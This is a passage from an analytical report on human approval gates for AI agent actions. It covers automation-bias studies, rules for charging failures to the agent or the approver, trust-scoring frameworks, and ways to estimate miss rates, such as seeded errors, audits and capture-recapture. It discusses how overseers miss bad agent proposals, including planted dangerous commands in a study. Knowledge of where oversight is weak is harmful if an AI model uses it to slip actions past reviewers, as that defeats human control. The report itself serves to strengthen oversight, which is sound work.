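If approvers miss errors because they aren't paying attention, holding them accountable might make them look harder. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students, simulated flights and an imperfect aid. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making students answer for other aspects of the task didn't bring the same benefit. Holding an approver accountable for clearing the queue quickly is therefore unlikely to reduce misses.

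Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience. If a company first tells approvers after an accident that they will answer for missed errors, the announcement cannot have made the earlier decision more careful.

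Later research gives some support to the idea that accountability helps. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. Wilkins had 40 people play a cooperative game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on only three of eleven measures, all concerning scores and resource sharing. This is weak evidence that accountability helps people catch errors, which the game didn't test directly.

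The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making some pilots accountable in a flight simulator didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards. They hadn't assigned those feelings, so careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

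Money and surveillance have had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, but no bonus would have taught participants the reporting rules. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall but didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect. However, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, and the 2025 work on intrinsic motivation found that motivation reduced the low-prevalence effect.

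I expect accountability to help most when the evidence is on the screen and the approver has time to read it, as in Skitka's flight task. It can hardly help when the approver can't see the danger from the prompt. These experiments were short, and none tested approvers who are held accountable for misses over months of routine prompts.

### Adding a second person

Another common proposal is to require two approvals. In the NASA report, Skitka tested a version of this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in each pair had to monitor the instruments. The pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot also did multiplication problems to represent a real crew's other duties.

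The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Across the whole experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people erred independently at that rate, both would make the same mistake only about 29% of the time. The pairs' error rate was nowhere near that low. They may have relied on each other, or the arithmetic may have distracted the co-pilots. With 48 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on paired visual searchers as inconclusive. Still, an organisation shouldn't estimate a pair's miss rate by multiplying the two approvers' individual rates.

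Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them followed fewer of the six wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training), but they missed just as many unreported events.

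### When it makes sense not to check

Approving an output without checking it is not always a lapse. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a monitor is complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires, and that even someone who follows it will miss some failures. A person who checked every output of a nearly perfect machine would waste time that could prevent more harm elsewhere.

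The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is bad, *d* the chance that a check would catch it, *L* the loss avoided by blocking it, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that 4% of an agent's proposals are bad, a careful check catches 60% of them, and a typical bad action costs $200 to repair. The expected saving from a check is 0.04 × 0.6 × $200 = $4.80. If the check takes two minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, it costs $3, so checking is worthwhile. If only 1% of proposals are bad, the expected saving falls to $1.20, and it makes sense to approve without checking. Checking breaks even when 2.5% of proposals are bad.

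Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how much information the prompt shows. For an action that could destroy $50,000 worth of data, the same check pays for itself if the chance of a mistake is higher than one in 10,000. For a mistake that would cost $200, if the prompt shows so little that a check catches only 5% of bad proposals, the expected saving at a 4% error rate is 40 cents, so a two-minute check that costs $3 loses $2.60 on average.

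A fuller calculation would also subtract the cost of false blocks. If checking led the developer to block 2% of good proposals, and each false block cost $10, the $4.80 saving would fall by about 19 cents.

This reasoning excuses approvers who check selectively, but not those who pay no attention to any prompt. An approver can often tell at a glance whether a command runs tests or deletes data, and should save careful reading for the deletion. The reasoning is a weak excuse for Skitka's students, who could have checked the aid by looking elsewhere on the same screen, although the joystick task competed for their attention.

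The approver and the organisation may also reach different answers, because the approver spends the time while the company or its customers usually bear the loss. Anthropic's testers, for instance, had nothing to lose from a wrong approval. Accountability can narrow this gap by giving the approver a stake in the loss, but it does not raise *d*, the chance that a check would succeed.

### Avoidable and built-in misses

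A miss counts most clearly against the approver when the prompt showed the danger, the approver had the time and knowledge to recognise it, and the stakes justified a check. An example is an unhurried approver accepting a command that plainly deletes a live customer database. Approving a routine-looking script whose contents the prompt doesn't show usually shouldn't count against the approver, unless they could easily have opened the script and had some reason to do so.

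CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the problem to organisations and technical design as well as to users, and the volume of prompts shows why. Decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the best of the four interfaces that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that speed, 200 prompts would take an hour and fifty minutes. An approver with only half an hour could properly read about 54, and the other 146 would go largely unexamined whoever had the job. Blaming that person for every miss among the 146 would make them a scapegoat for a staffing decision. But the approver still chooses which 54 to read, and may deserve blame for studying test runs while approving a deletion unread.

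Lapses of attention are harder to classify because they are an individual approver's mistakes, but long runs of harmless prompts make them likely in almost anyone. A fair standard is what careful approvers would miss with the same prompts, workload and time. In the worked example, the approver missed 30 of 40 bad proposals. If careful approvers would have missed 16, the approver's own conduct accounts for about 14 misses and the conditions account for the rest. This comparison cannot identify which 14 of the 30 a more careful person would have caught.

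## Rules for charging a failed action to a record

Working out how many misses a careful approver would have avoided takes time and judgement, and few organisations will do it for every failure. A charging rule sets out in advance which record a failure counts against.

Investigating each failure often doesn't make charging fairer, because the findings aren't dependable. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), automated attribution names the right agent only 53.5% of the time, so it can suggest candidates to a human reviewer but shouldn't decide the verdict. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a model traced 88 failed runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake, and in 37 of them it found that the error had entered at an earlier step. The same failure could therefore go on different records, depending on whether the rule charges whoever introduced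 the error or whoever made the decisive mistake.

In the worked example, the agent made 40 bad proposals in 1,000 and the approver let 30 of them through. Five simple rules turn those facts into these records:

| Charging rule | Agent record | Approver record | Pair record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 30 harms in 970 actions (3.1%) | No errors | None |
| Approver only | No errors | 30 harms | None |
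| Both in full | 30 harms (3.1%) | 30 harms | None |
| Equal split | 15 harms (1.5%) | 15 harms | None |
| Separate records | 40 bad proposals in 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 misses in 40 (75%), 20 false blocks in 960 (2.1%) | 30 harms in 1,000 proposals (3.0%) |

### Charging one party

Charging the agent for every harm is the easiest rule to apply. It requires only a record of which actions ran and which of those did harm, so nobody has to find out whether the blocked proposals were bad. It also stops a developer from blaming a reviewer for a faulty product. That excuse is weak, because Anthropic's testers blocked fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

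*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, applies this rule to serious failures. It gives agents job titles based on how much freedom they have. A "Junior" agent needs a person's approval for every action, while a "Senior" agent acts first and notifies people afterwards. Promotion from Junior to Senior requires a period without critical incidents, with no exception for incidents caused by actions a person approved.

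*AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing failures in multi-agent systems, is more lenient. It blames an agent only if the agent violated a duty registered for it. An agent that follows every duty and reasons consistently but still reaches a wrong answer has made an honest error and bears no blame. That standard is sensible for assigning blame, but a reliability score has to include honest errors, because an agent will keep making them even if it follows all its instructions.

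The best argument for charging the approver alone is that the agent only makes a suggestion. The approver makes the final decision, and often knows things the agent doesn't, such as whether anyone still uses a database. This argument makes sense for drafting tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that drafts a summary of a company's earnings call, which an analyst then publishes under their own name. It would be unsurprising if the analyst took the blame for a wrong figure.

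The argument for blaming the approver is weaker when the approver faces hundreds of terse prompts a day, many of which don't show the danger. Even if blaming the approver is fair, the rule makes the agent's record useless for measuring reliability, because the record would show no errors whether the agent made 40 bad proposals or 400.

### Charging both parties

Each of the 30 harms required both a bad proposal and an approval, so either party could have prevented it. Charging each harm in full to both parties records this. *VerifyMAS* (2026), which uses a model to attribute failures in multi-agent systems, similarly lets the model name several agents for one failure, each with its own entry. The model leaves out an agent that merely followed another's faulty instructions, unless its own action also contributed. Under the same test, a human approver who accepted a bad proposal would normally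 get an entry, because the approval contributed to the harm.

Full charges overcount harms when someone adds the records together. In the example, 30 harms produce 60 charges, so a manager who totalled the charges to count the harms would get twice the true figure.

Splitting each charge solves that problem. With 15 harms on each record, the total is 30, which is convenient for dividing a repair bill between the team that runs the agent and the team that reviews it. But nothing in the facts supports equal shares. A 70–30 split, with 21 harms on one record and nine on the other, also totals 30. Formal methods such as the Shapley value, which *AUDITA* includes as a comparison, calculate the shares from what each party contributed. Any split of the harms still understates how often the agent errs. With equal shares, its error rate is 1.5%, although 4% of its proposals were bad.

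### Keeping separate records

With separate records, the agent's record counts bad proposals, the approver's counts wrong decisions about proposals, and the pair's counts harms, which are not divided between the two. The main argument for this is that different failures need different remedies. The organisation needs a better agent if too many proposals are bad, but clearer prompts, more time for review or better-trained approvers if too many bad proposals are approved.

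*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) keeps four checks on benchmark scores separate for the same reason. The checks test whether the benchmark's grading supports the score, whether the agent earned it, whether the agent reported its result truthfully, and whether the result holds up when the agent repeats the task. Averaging the four would hide which one had failed. In the main experiment, only 19 of 84 recorded passes satisfied all four checks, and different agents failed for different reasons.

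*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a further division, treating an agent's reputation as a portfolio of credentials for particular kinds of work, such as translating legal documents, instead of a single score. An agent that rarely makes a bad proposal when editing text may still make many when changing a database, so an average over both would mislead anyone who used the agent for only one.

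### Changing only the approver

A score that describes the agent shouldn't change unless the agent's behavior does. Suppose a stricter approver takes over and blocks 36 of the 40 bad proposals, while still blocking 20 good ones. Now 944 actions run, and four of them do harm.

| Charging rule | Agent's error rate, original approver | Agent's error rate, strict approver | Do false blocks count? | Do blocked bad proposals count? |
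|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 3.1% | 0.4% | No | No |
| Approver only | 0% | 0% | No | No |
| Both in full | 3.1% | 0.4% | No | No |
| Equal split | 1.5% | 0.2% | No | No |
| Separate records | 4.0% | 4.0% | Yes, against the approver | Yes, against the agent |

Charging every harm to the agent lowers its error rate by 86%, even though its proposals have not improved. Charging only the approver gives the agent a stable figure, but only because the agent's record is always empty. With separate records, the improvement correctly appears under the approver, whose miss rate falls from 75% to 10%, and the pair, whose harm rate falls from 3.0% to 0.4%. The agent's rate stays at 4.0%.

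The distortion can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent makes 100 bad proposals in 1,000 and works with the strict approver, who misses 10 of them. If the strict approver blocks good proposals at the same rate as before, about 890 actions run and 1.1% do harm. The first agent, working with the original approver, has a harm rate of 3.1%. The second agent looks nearly three times as safe, so a company might let it act without approval. It would then do 100 harmful things per 1,000 actions, compared with 40 for the first agent.

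An approver's record also depends on the agent. Suppose one approver sees 40 bad proposals and misses 30, while another works with a much worse agent, sees 200 and misses 40. If each resulting harm counts against the approver, the second has the worse record, even though they caught 80% of the bad proposals and the first caught only 25%. Even the miss rate depends partly on how rare and how plausible the agent's errors are.

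### Counting blocked proposals

When an approver blocks a proposal, there is no harm to charge, so rules that count only harms don't count the block. If an approver blocked all 1,000 proposals, both the approver and the agent would have perfect records under those rules, even though 960 useful actions never ran. Of the five rules, only the one that keeps separate records counts false blocks.

Bad proposals that the approver catches are also evidence that the agent makes mistakes. In the example, the original approver stopped 10 and the strict one stopped 36. An organisation that discards this evidence will learn the agent's true error rate only after removing the approver. Rabanser and colleagues follow a similar principle in their measure of compliance, which counts a broken constraint even if no immediate harm is visible.

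Separate records take more work than the other rules because they can't be compiled from the log alone. The 4.0% in the example is known only because the example was invented. A real organisation would have to estimate it, for instance by having experts examine a sample of proposals.

### Agent accuracy and deployed reliability

Chatrath and colleagues separate the agent's record from the joint record of the agent and its human reviewer. In their study of patient-record audits, each agent completed all 750 cases alone, which gave its autonomous accuracy. The researchers then used the saved runs to calculate how different confidence thresholds for human review would affect the joint record. Because the agent had already finished its work, neither the threshold nor the quality of the reviewers could change its verdicts.

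They used half the cases to choose each threshold, picking the one that required the least human review while exceeding the reliability target by five percentage points. They then tested it on the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reached the target. The calculation assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received.

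The two almost equally accurate systems mentioned earlier were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review even though it was 0.3 percentage points more accurate without review.

The difference came from how well each agent's confidence distinguished its correct audits from its incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect audit, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%. The published figures imply that about 84% of the audits accepted without review were correct for Sonnet 5 and about 78% for GPT-5.4. A record that counts only errors would miss this difference, which matters to anyone paying the reviewers.

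The size of the gap is less certain because both systems overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. Agents report only a limited number of confidence values, so there may be no threshold that meets the target exactly. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave reliability far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

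The calculation also shows how much the result depends on the reviewers. If they resolved 70% of their cases instead of 90%, the estimated reliability would fall to about 80% with Sonnet 5 and 75% with GPT-5.4. Reviewers must succeed at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so only Sonnet 5 would still qualify. Neither agent's autonomous accuracy would change.

Crediting an agent with the pair's result can be misleading, as it is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its confidence scores took only five values, and no threshold met the requirement unless every case went to a human reviewer. The agent and its reviewers together had an estimated reliability of 90%, the highest of the 16 pairs, but that figure was the reviewers' assumed success rate. Seven of the other agents were more accurate on their own.

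Approving commands during a task is harder to analyse than reviewing finished audits, because a rejection changes what the agent does next. Suppose the agent revises each blocked bad proposal once, and half the revisions are still bad. The agent would make 45 bad proposals in 1,010 (4.5%) with the original approver and 58 in 1,036 (5.6%) with the strict one, so it would look less reliable with the better approver. Reporting first attempts separately from revisions would fix this in the simple case, but not when a rejection early in a task changes all the later steps. Chatrath and colleagues accept that measuring such arrangements requires running the agent with the approval process in place, and leave large-scale tests of this to future work.

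### Approval in published trust scores

Some proposals for scoring agents leave out human approval. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) calculates a trust score from 0 to 100 as a weighted average of ten measures, including the quality of the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its resistance to attack. If the score for security, faithfulness to tool outputs or consistent execution is 29.9 or lower, the total cannot exceed 30, so that good results elsewhere don't hide a critical failure.

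AgentAudit also identifies the cause of a failure, but it considers only stages of the agent's own process, faulty tools and attacks. The record it analyses doesn't include an approver's decisions, and the method has no rule for scoring a tool call that a person blocked. The score does count some errors that aren't the model's own, though not an approver's. For example, a wrong result from a tool lowers the measure of tool correctness, which makes up 15% of the score, even if the model reports that result faithfully. The four checks that Sediqin and colleagues apply to benchmark results don't cover approval either, which is reasonable for tests that agents take without an approver. But neither method can show how an agent will perform at an approval gate.

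The Cloud Security Alliance uses approvals as evidence of the agent's accuracy. A Junior agent becomes eligible for promotion after four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. A wrong recommendation that the approver accepts therefore counts as a success for the agent, unless it leads to a critical incident. In the worked example, the agent passes with the original approver, who accepts 970 of 1,000 proposals (97.0%), but fails with the strict approver, who accepts 944 (94.4%).

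The acceptance threshold can also allow far more bad proposals than it appears to. With an approver who misses 75% of bad proposals and blocks 2.1% of good ones, an agent could pass even if 12% of its proposals were bad. With the strict approver, it would fail if much more than 3% were bad. Promotion also depends on security tests, a clean incident history and sign-off from several managers. The framework lists approval fatigue as a main risk for Junior agents, but fatigue raises the acceptance rate and so makes promotion easier.

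Hsu and colleagues address this more directly in a working draft, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, which describes a reliability profile that a bank could keep for each agent it uses. The profile classifies an agent as having a person approve every important action only if the approval logs show real scrutiny. The evidence includes how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many deliberately wrong proposals they catch in tests. If approvers accept proposals by reflex, the profile classifies the agent as more autonomous, whatever the software settings require.

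This prevents a company from claiming the benefit of a check that nobody performs. However, the outcome depends on which evidence the company uses, since a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that approvers are careless. The planted errors are more informative, but the draft reports no results from testing real approvers with them.

### Different decisions, different records

A company choosing an agent that will eventually work alone should compare how often each candidate makes bad proposals, weighted by the damage they would do. If people will keep approving the agent's actions, the company should also test each candidate with its own approvers. Suppose two agents each make 40 bad proposals in 1,000, but approvers catch 30 of one agent's errors because they are obvious, and only 10 of the other's. The agents' own records are identical, yet the first would take 10 harmful actions and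 the second 30. If people will review only some of the work, the company also needs to know how well each agent's confidence predicts its mistakes, as the comparison of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 showed.

Appraising a reviewer requires comparing both their miss rate and their false-block rate with those of other people who judged similar proposals under similar conditions. The pair's harm rate is a poor basis because a reviewer can improve it by moving to a better agent.

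A customer who wants to know how often the service will do harm needs the combined rate for the agent and approver, because losing records does the same harm whether the agent proposed too many deletions or the approver read too few prompts. But the company needs the separate rates to work out how to keep a promise about harm. If it promises that no more than 1% of proposals will end in harm, and 4% of the agent's proposals are bad, the approver can miss at most a quarter of the bad ones. If the approver misses 75% of them, no more than about 1.3% of the agent's proposals can be bad. The customer may also want a promise about how much useful work gets done, because the company could keep the first promise by blocking everything.

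Such promises hold only for the arrangement the company has measured. In the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose, a profile expires after a set period, or sooner if a new model, tool or permission changes what the agent can do. A vendor's test results can support a claim about a particular bank's use of an agent but cannot replace it. This is especially true of human approval. A vendor can test how often its agent makes bad proposals but cannot know how carefully the bank's staff will read them. Hsu and colleagues argue that even an independent assessor would need the bank's own approval logs to find that out.

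## Estimating the agent's and the approver's error rates separately

An approval log can't supply the two rates that separate records need, because nobody sees what the blocked proposals would have done.

### Missing outcomes

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when somebody's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. One of their examples is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that person, so the recorded cases are the ones the judge thought safe.

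At an approval gate, the missing cases include every bad proposal that the approver recognised, so the log gives only limits on the agent's error rate. If *n* proposals led to *H* harms and *B* blocks, the rate lies between

*H*/*n* and (*H* + *B*)/*n*.

The worked example has 30 harms and 30 blocks, so the limits on the agent's error rate are 3% and 6%. The strict approver from the previous section let four harms through and blocked 56 proposals, so the limits are 0.4% and 6%. The more proposals an approver blocks, the less precisely we can estimate the agent's error rate from the log.

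The gap is also one-sided, since a company can use its approval log to test a stricter replacement for its approver but not a more lenient one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on very small loans. When the model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether its extra refusals were right. When it was more lenient, there were no records because nobody had made the loans.

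### Comparing approvers by random assignment

A company can compare two approvers without knowing what any blocked proposal would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) to compare people who decide with an AI's recommendation with people who decide without one. A person makes every decision, but the cases that come with a recommendation are chosen at random.

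Suppose a company randomly sends 1,000 proposals to the original approver and another 1,000 to the strict one. Each should receive about the same number of bad proposals. The original approver lets through 30 harms and the strict one four, so the strict approver must have caught about 26 more bad proposals. The strict approver also blocked 26 more proposals in total (56 compared with 30), which leaves no room for extra false blocks. In general,

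extra false blocks = extra blocks − harms avoided.

The same arithmetic works for comparing two designs of the approval prompt. It doesn't give either approver's miss rate, since the total number of bad proposals is still unknown. It also assumes that a decision on one proposal doesn't affect the others, an assumption that fails when the agent revises whatever the approver rejects.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a related technique, contraction, for comparing a model with human decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient person's cases, because those have the most recorded outcomes. The model then rejects more of them until the total rejection rate matches a stricter person's. In the example, an automated check would reject another 26 of the original approver's 970 approved actions, to reach 56 rejections. If fewer than four harms remained, the check would have done better than the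 strict approver at the same rejection rate. The comparison is fair only if both approvers received similar proposals.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the rates themselves, someone has to find out whether the blocked proposals were sound. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for a biased sample often fail when the decision determines which outcomes are observed, even if the data include everything the decision-maker saw. If approvers block every request to delete a database, for example, there are no approved deletions from which to estimate what the blocked ones would have done.

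An approval gate has one advantage over a bail court, which is that experts can examine a blocked proposal afterwards without letting it run. They don't need to examine everything. If they choose proposals at random, with known probabilities, each bad one they find can stand for the similar ones they skipped:

estimated bad proposals = sum of 1/*π* over the bad proposals found,

where *π* is the probability that the experts would audit that proposal. A bad proposal with a one-in-ten chance of an audit counts as ten.

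Suppose that only 20 of the 30 harms in the example have been discovered. Experts audit half of the 30 blocked proposals and a tenth of the 950 approved actions that seem fine. On average, they will find five bad proposals among the blocked ones, each counted twice because half were audited, and one among the approved actions, counted ten times because a tenth were audited. The estimated total of bad proposals is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, which matches the true number.

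The estimate from a single audit would often be far from that figure. The experts have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten hidden failures, and the estimate's 95% margin of error is about 20. Auditing half of the apparently successful actions would cut the margin to about nine, but the experts would have to audit 380 more actions. Auditing every blocked proposal instead would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the approved actions.

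The auditors' mistakes matter more when bad proposals are rare. If they wrongly marked 1% of good proposals as bad, they would add nearly ten false errors to the 40 real ones.

Another way to learn outcomes is to approve some doubtful proposals on purpose. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that, when cases are indistinguishable, the best policy uses a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Deliberately approving doubtful proposals could make sense for edits that are easy to undo, but it would be reckless for payments or deletions.

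### Sandboxes and blind reviews

For many technical actions, a company can run the blocked proposal in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where damage doesn't matter. This replaces an auditor's opinion with an observed result. The copy has to match the system at the time of the decision, or a command that would have deleted live files may delete nothing. A sandbox test also can't show whether the user wanted the result. It would confirm that the agent's command deletes the shared branches, but not whether the user meant those branches by "clean up old branches". Messages to customers are even harder to test this way.

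Before deployment a company can avoid the problem by letting the agent finish every test case alone, as Chatrath and colleagues did.

When the question is one of judgement, a second person can review a sample of proposals, but they shouldn't know the first decision. Watson and Sides (2018) explain in *Check Mate* that telling the second checker what to expect can create a false expectation that makes them miss the error. They quote a healthcare definition of double-checking that requires the first practitioner not to say what the second should see. In their own work for a British nuclear operator, they found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine and that some staff relied on someone else to spot errors.

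A blind reviewer at an approval gate should therefore not see the approver's decision or, at first, the agent's reason for the action. The review is still only a second opinion, so when the reviewer and the approver disagree, the company needs a sandbox run or a more expert judge to settle who was right.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Audits of real proposals turn up few bad ones, so they take a long time to measure an approver's error rate. Seeding errors is faster, and airports have done it on a very large scale. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

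Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of these images must take extra training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years, to find how many tests it takes to measure an individual. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if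 the score has consequences for the person.

The airport put a fictional threat in 2.9% of images. At that rate, an approver would have to answer about 7,400 prompts to see 214 seeded errors, which would take 15 working weeks at 100 prompts a day. The number of seeded errors needed also depends on how much people differ. As the airport's average score rose towards the maximum over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart, and in the final half-year no screener had seen enough images for a reliability of 0.9.

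The projection scores partly predict how well screeners detect real threats. In 1,184 covert tests, screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so the scores are better for ranking screeners than for predicting how many threats each will miss.

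One reason may be that many of the projected images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the image had visible flaws or because the weapon was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Seeded commands could also look unrealistic, and an approver who learned to recognise the tester's style would score well without getting better at catching the agent's own mistakes.

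Buser and colleagues also can't tell whether scores rose because screeners improved or because the pictures became familiar. They note that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that its image contains no fictional threat. Their data contained no usable count of false alarms, so the scores reflect only misses.

At an approval gate, a good seeded test helps measure the agent as well. Dividing harms per proposal by the miss rate *m* gives the agent's error rate:

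*q* = (*H*/*n*) / *m*.

If the approver in the example misses 75% of seeded errors, the 30 harms imply 30/0.75 = 40 bad proposals. Ten of the 30 blocks were then correct and 20 were false, which completes the records of both the agent and the approver. But if the seeds are too easy and the approver misses only half of them, the estimate rises to 60 bad proposals. Seeds that are too easy therefore make the approver look better than it is and the agent look worse. Unnoticed harms lower the estimate of the agent's error rate.

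### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂ and both find *c* of the same ones, the estimated total is

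*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *c*.

If the second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, the second probably found half of all errors. This holds only if each reviewer is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed.

In Anthropic's study, testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, the automated check blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The estimated total is 143 × 937 / 137, or 978, which is 7% too low. The error is much larger for the commands that escaped both, which the method is meant to estimate. Testers and the check together blocked 943, so the method implies that 35 escaped both, when the real number was 110.

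The shortfall arises because the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same errors. The check blocked 96% of the commands that testers had blocked, but only 88% of those that testers had approved. Presumably some commands looked more dangerous than others, which made both the testers and the check more likely to block them. If the two had erred independently, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, give or take seven, but they blocked six. This modest dependence was enough to hide two-thirds of the errors that both missed.

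If the reviewers tend to miss the same bad proposals, the estimated total is best read as a minimum. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. If an approver caught 10 bad proposals and a blind reviewer caught 20, with five in common, the estimate would be 40 bad proposals in total. With four in common it would be 50, and with six it would be about 33.

### When one error leads to another

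Safety engineers have long had to estimate how often a checker will repeat someone else's mistake. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for nuclear power plants. A 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* gives the example of a worker who has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open each of two valves. If the failures are independent, the chance of failing to open both is 1 in 10,000, but if a worker who fails to open the first is certain to fail on the second, the chance is 1 in 100.

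THERP adjusts the second error rate for five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

Here *k* is the chance that the second person would fail if the two errors were unrelated, *a* is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, and *m* is the chance that the second person fails given that the first has. At an approval gate, *m* is the approver's miss rate. The table applies the formulas to an agent that makes 40 bad proposals and an approver who would miss 20% of them when judging independently.

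| Dependence | Formula for the miss rate | Miss rate if *k* = 20% | Harms from 40 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 8 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 24% | About 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 31% | About 13 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 60% | 24 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40 |

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the approver's miss rate is correct if the miss rate was measured on that agent's own errors, shown to the approver in the usual way. It is a mistake to use a miss rate from elsewhere, such as a test in which the approver worked without the agent's explanation. Suppose an agent takes "clean up old branches" to include the shared server. It will describe the deletion as the cleanup the user asked for, and an approver who relies on that description will probably share the misunderstanding. If the agent errs on 4% of proposals and the approver misses 20% of errors when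 judging independently, multiplying the two rates predicts eight harms per 1,000 proposals. If the approver's judgment depends heavily on the agent's, so that the approver misses 60% of the agent's errors, there would be 24.

Whaley and Kelly (2012), whose *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* covers a related method, likewise attribute dependence to a shared misunderstanding of the situation. They argue that new information breaks the dependence if it is enough to change the person's mind. A list of the branches about to be deleted might do that. They also distinguish mistaken beliefs from slips, which don't make a later error more likely. If the agent understood the task but typed the wrong folder name, its description would contradict the command, and an attentive approver could notice.

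Extra approvers give less protection than they would if their errors were independent. When people check the same work one after another, the SPAR-H rule is to assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who work right beside the operator and whose relationship encourages trust, and they warn analysts against assuming dependence everywhere. Approvers who all read the same explanation from the agent seem more like those checkers than like independent inspectors.

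The weights in THERP have no documented empirical basis, as Yang and Park point out, and the handbook itself recommended revising them. They estimated *a* from counts instead. If the first task failed *w* times and both tasks failed *j* times,

*a* = (*j* − *wk*) / (*w*(1 − *k*)).

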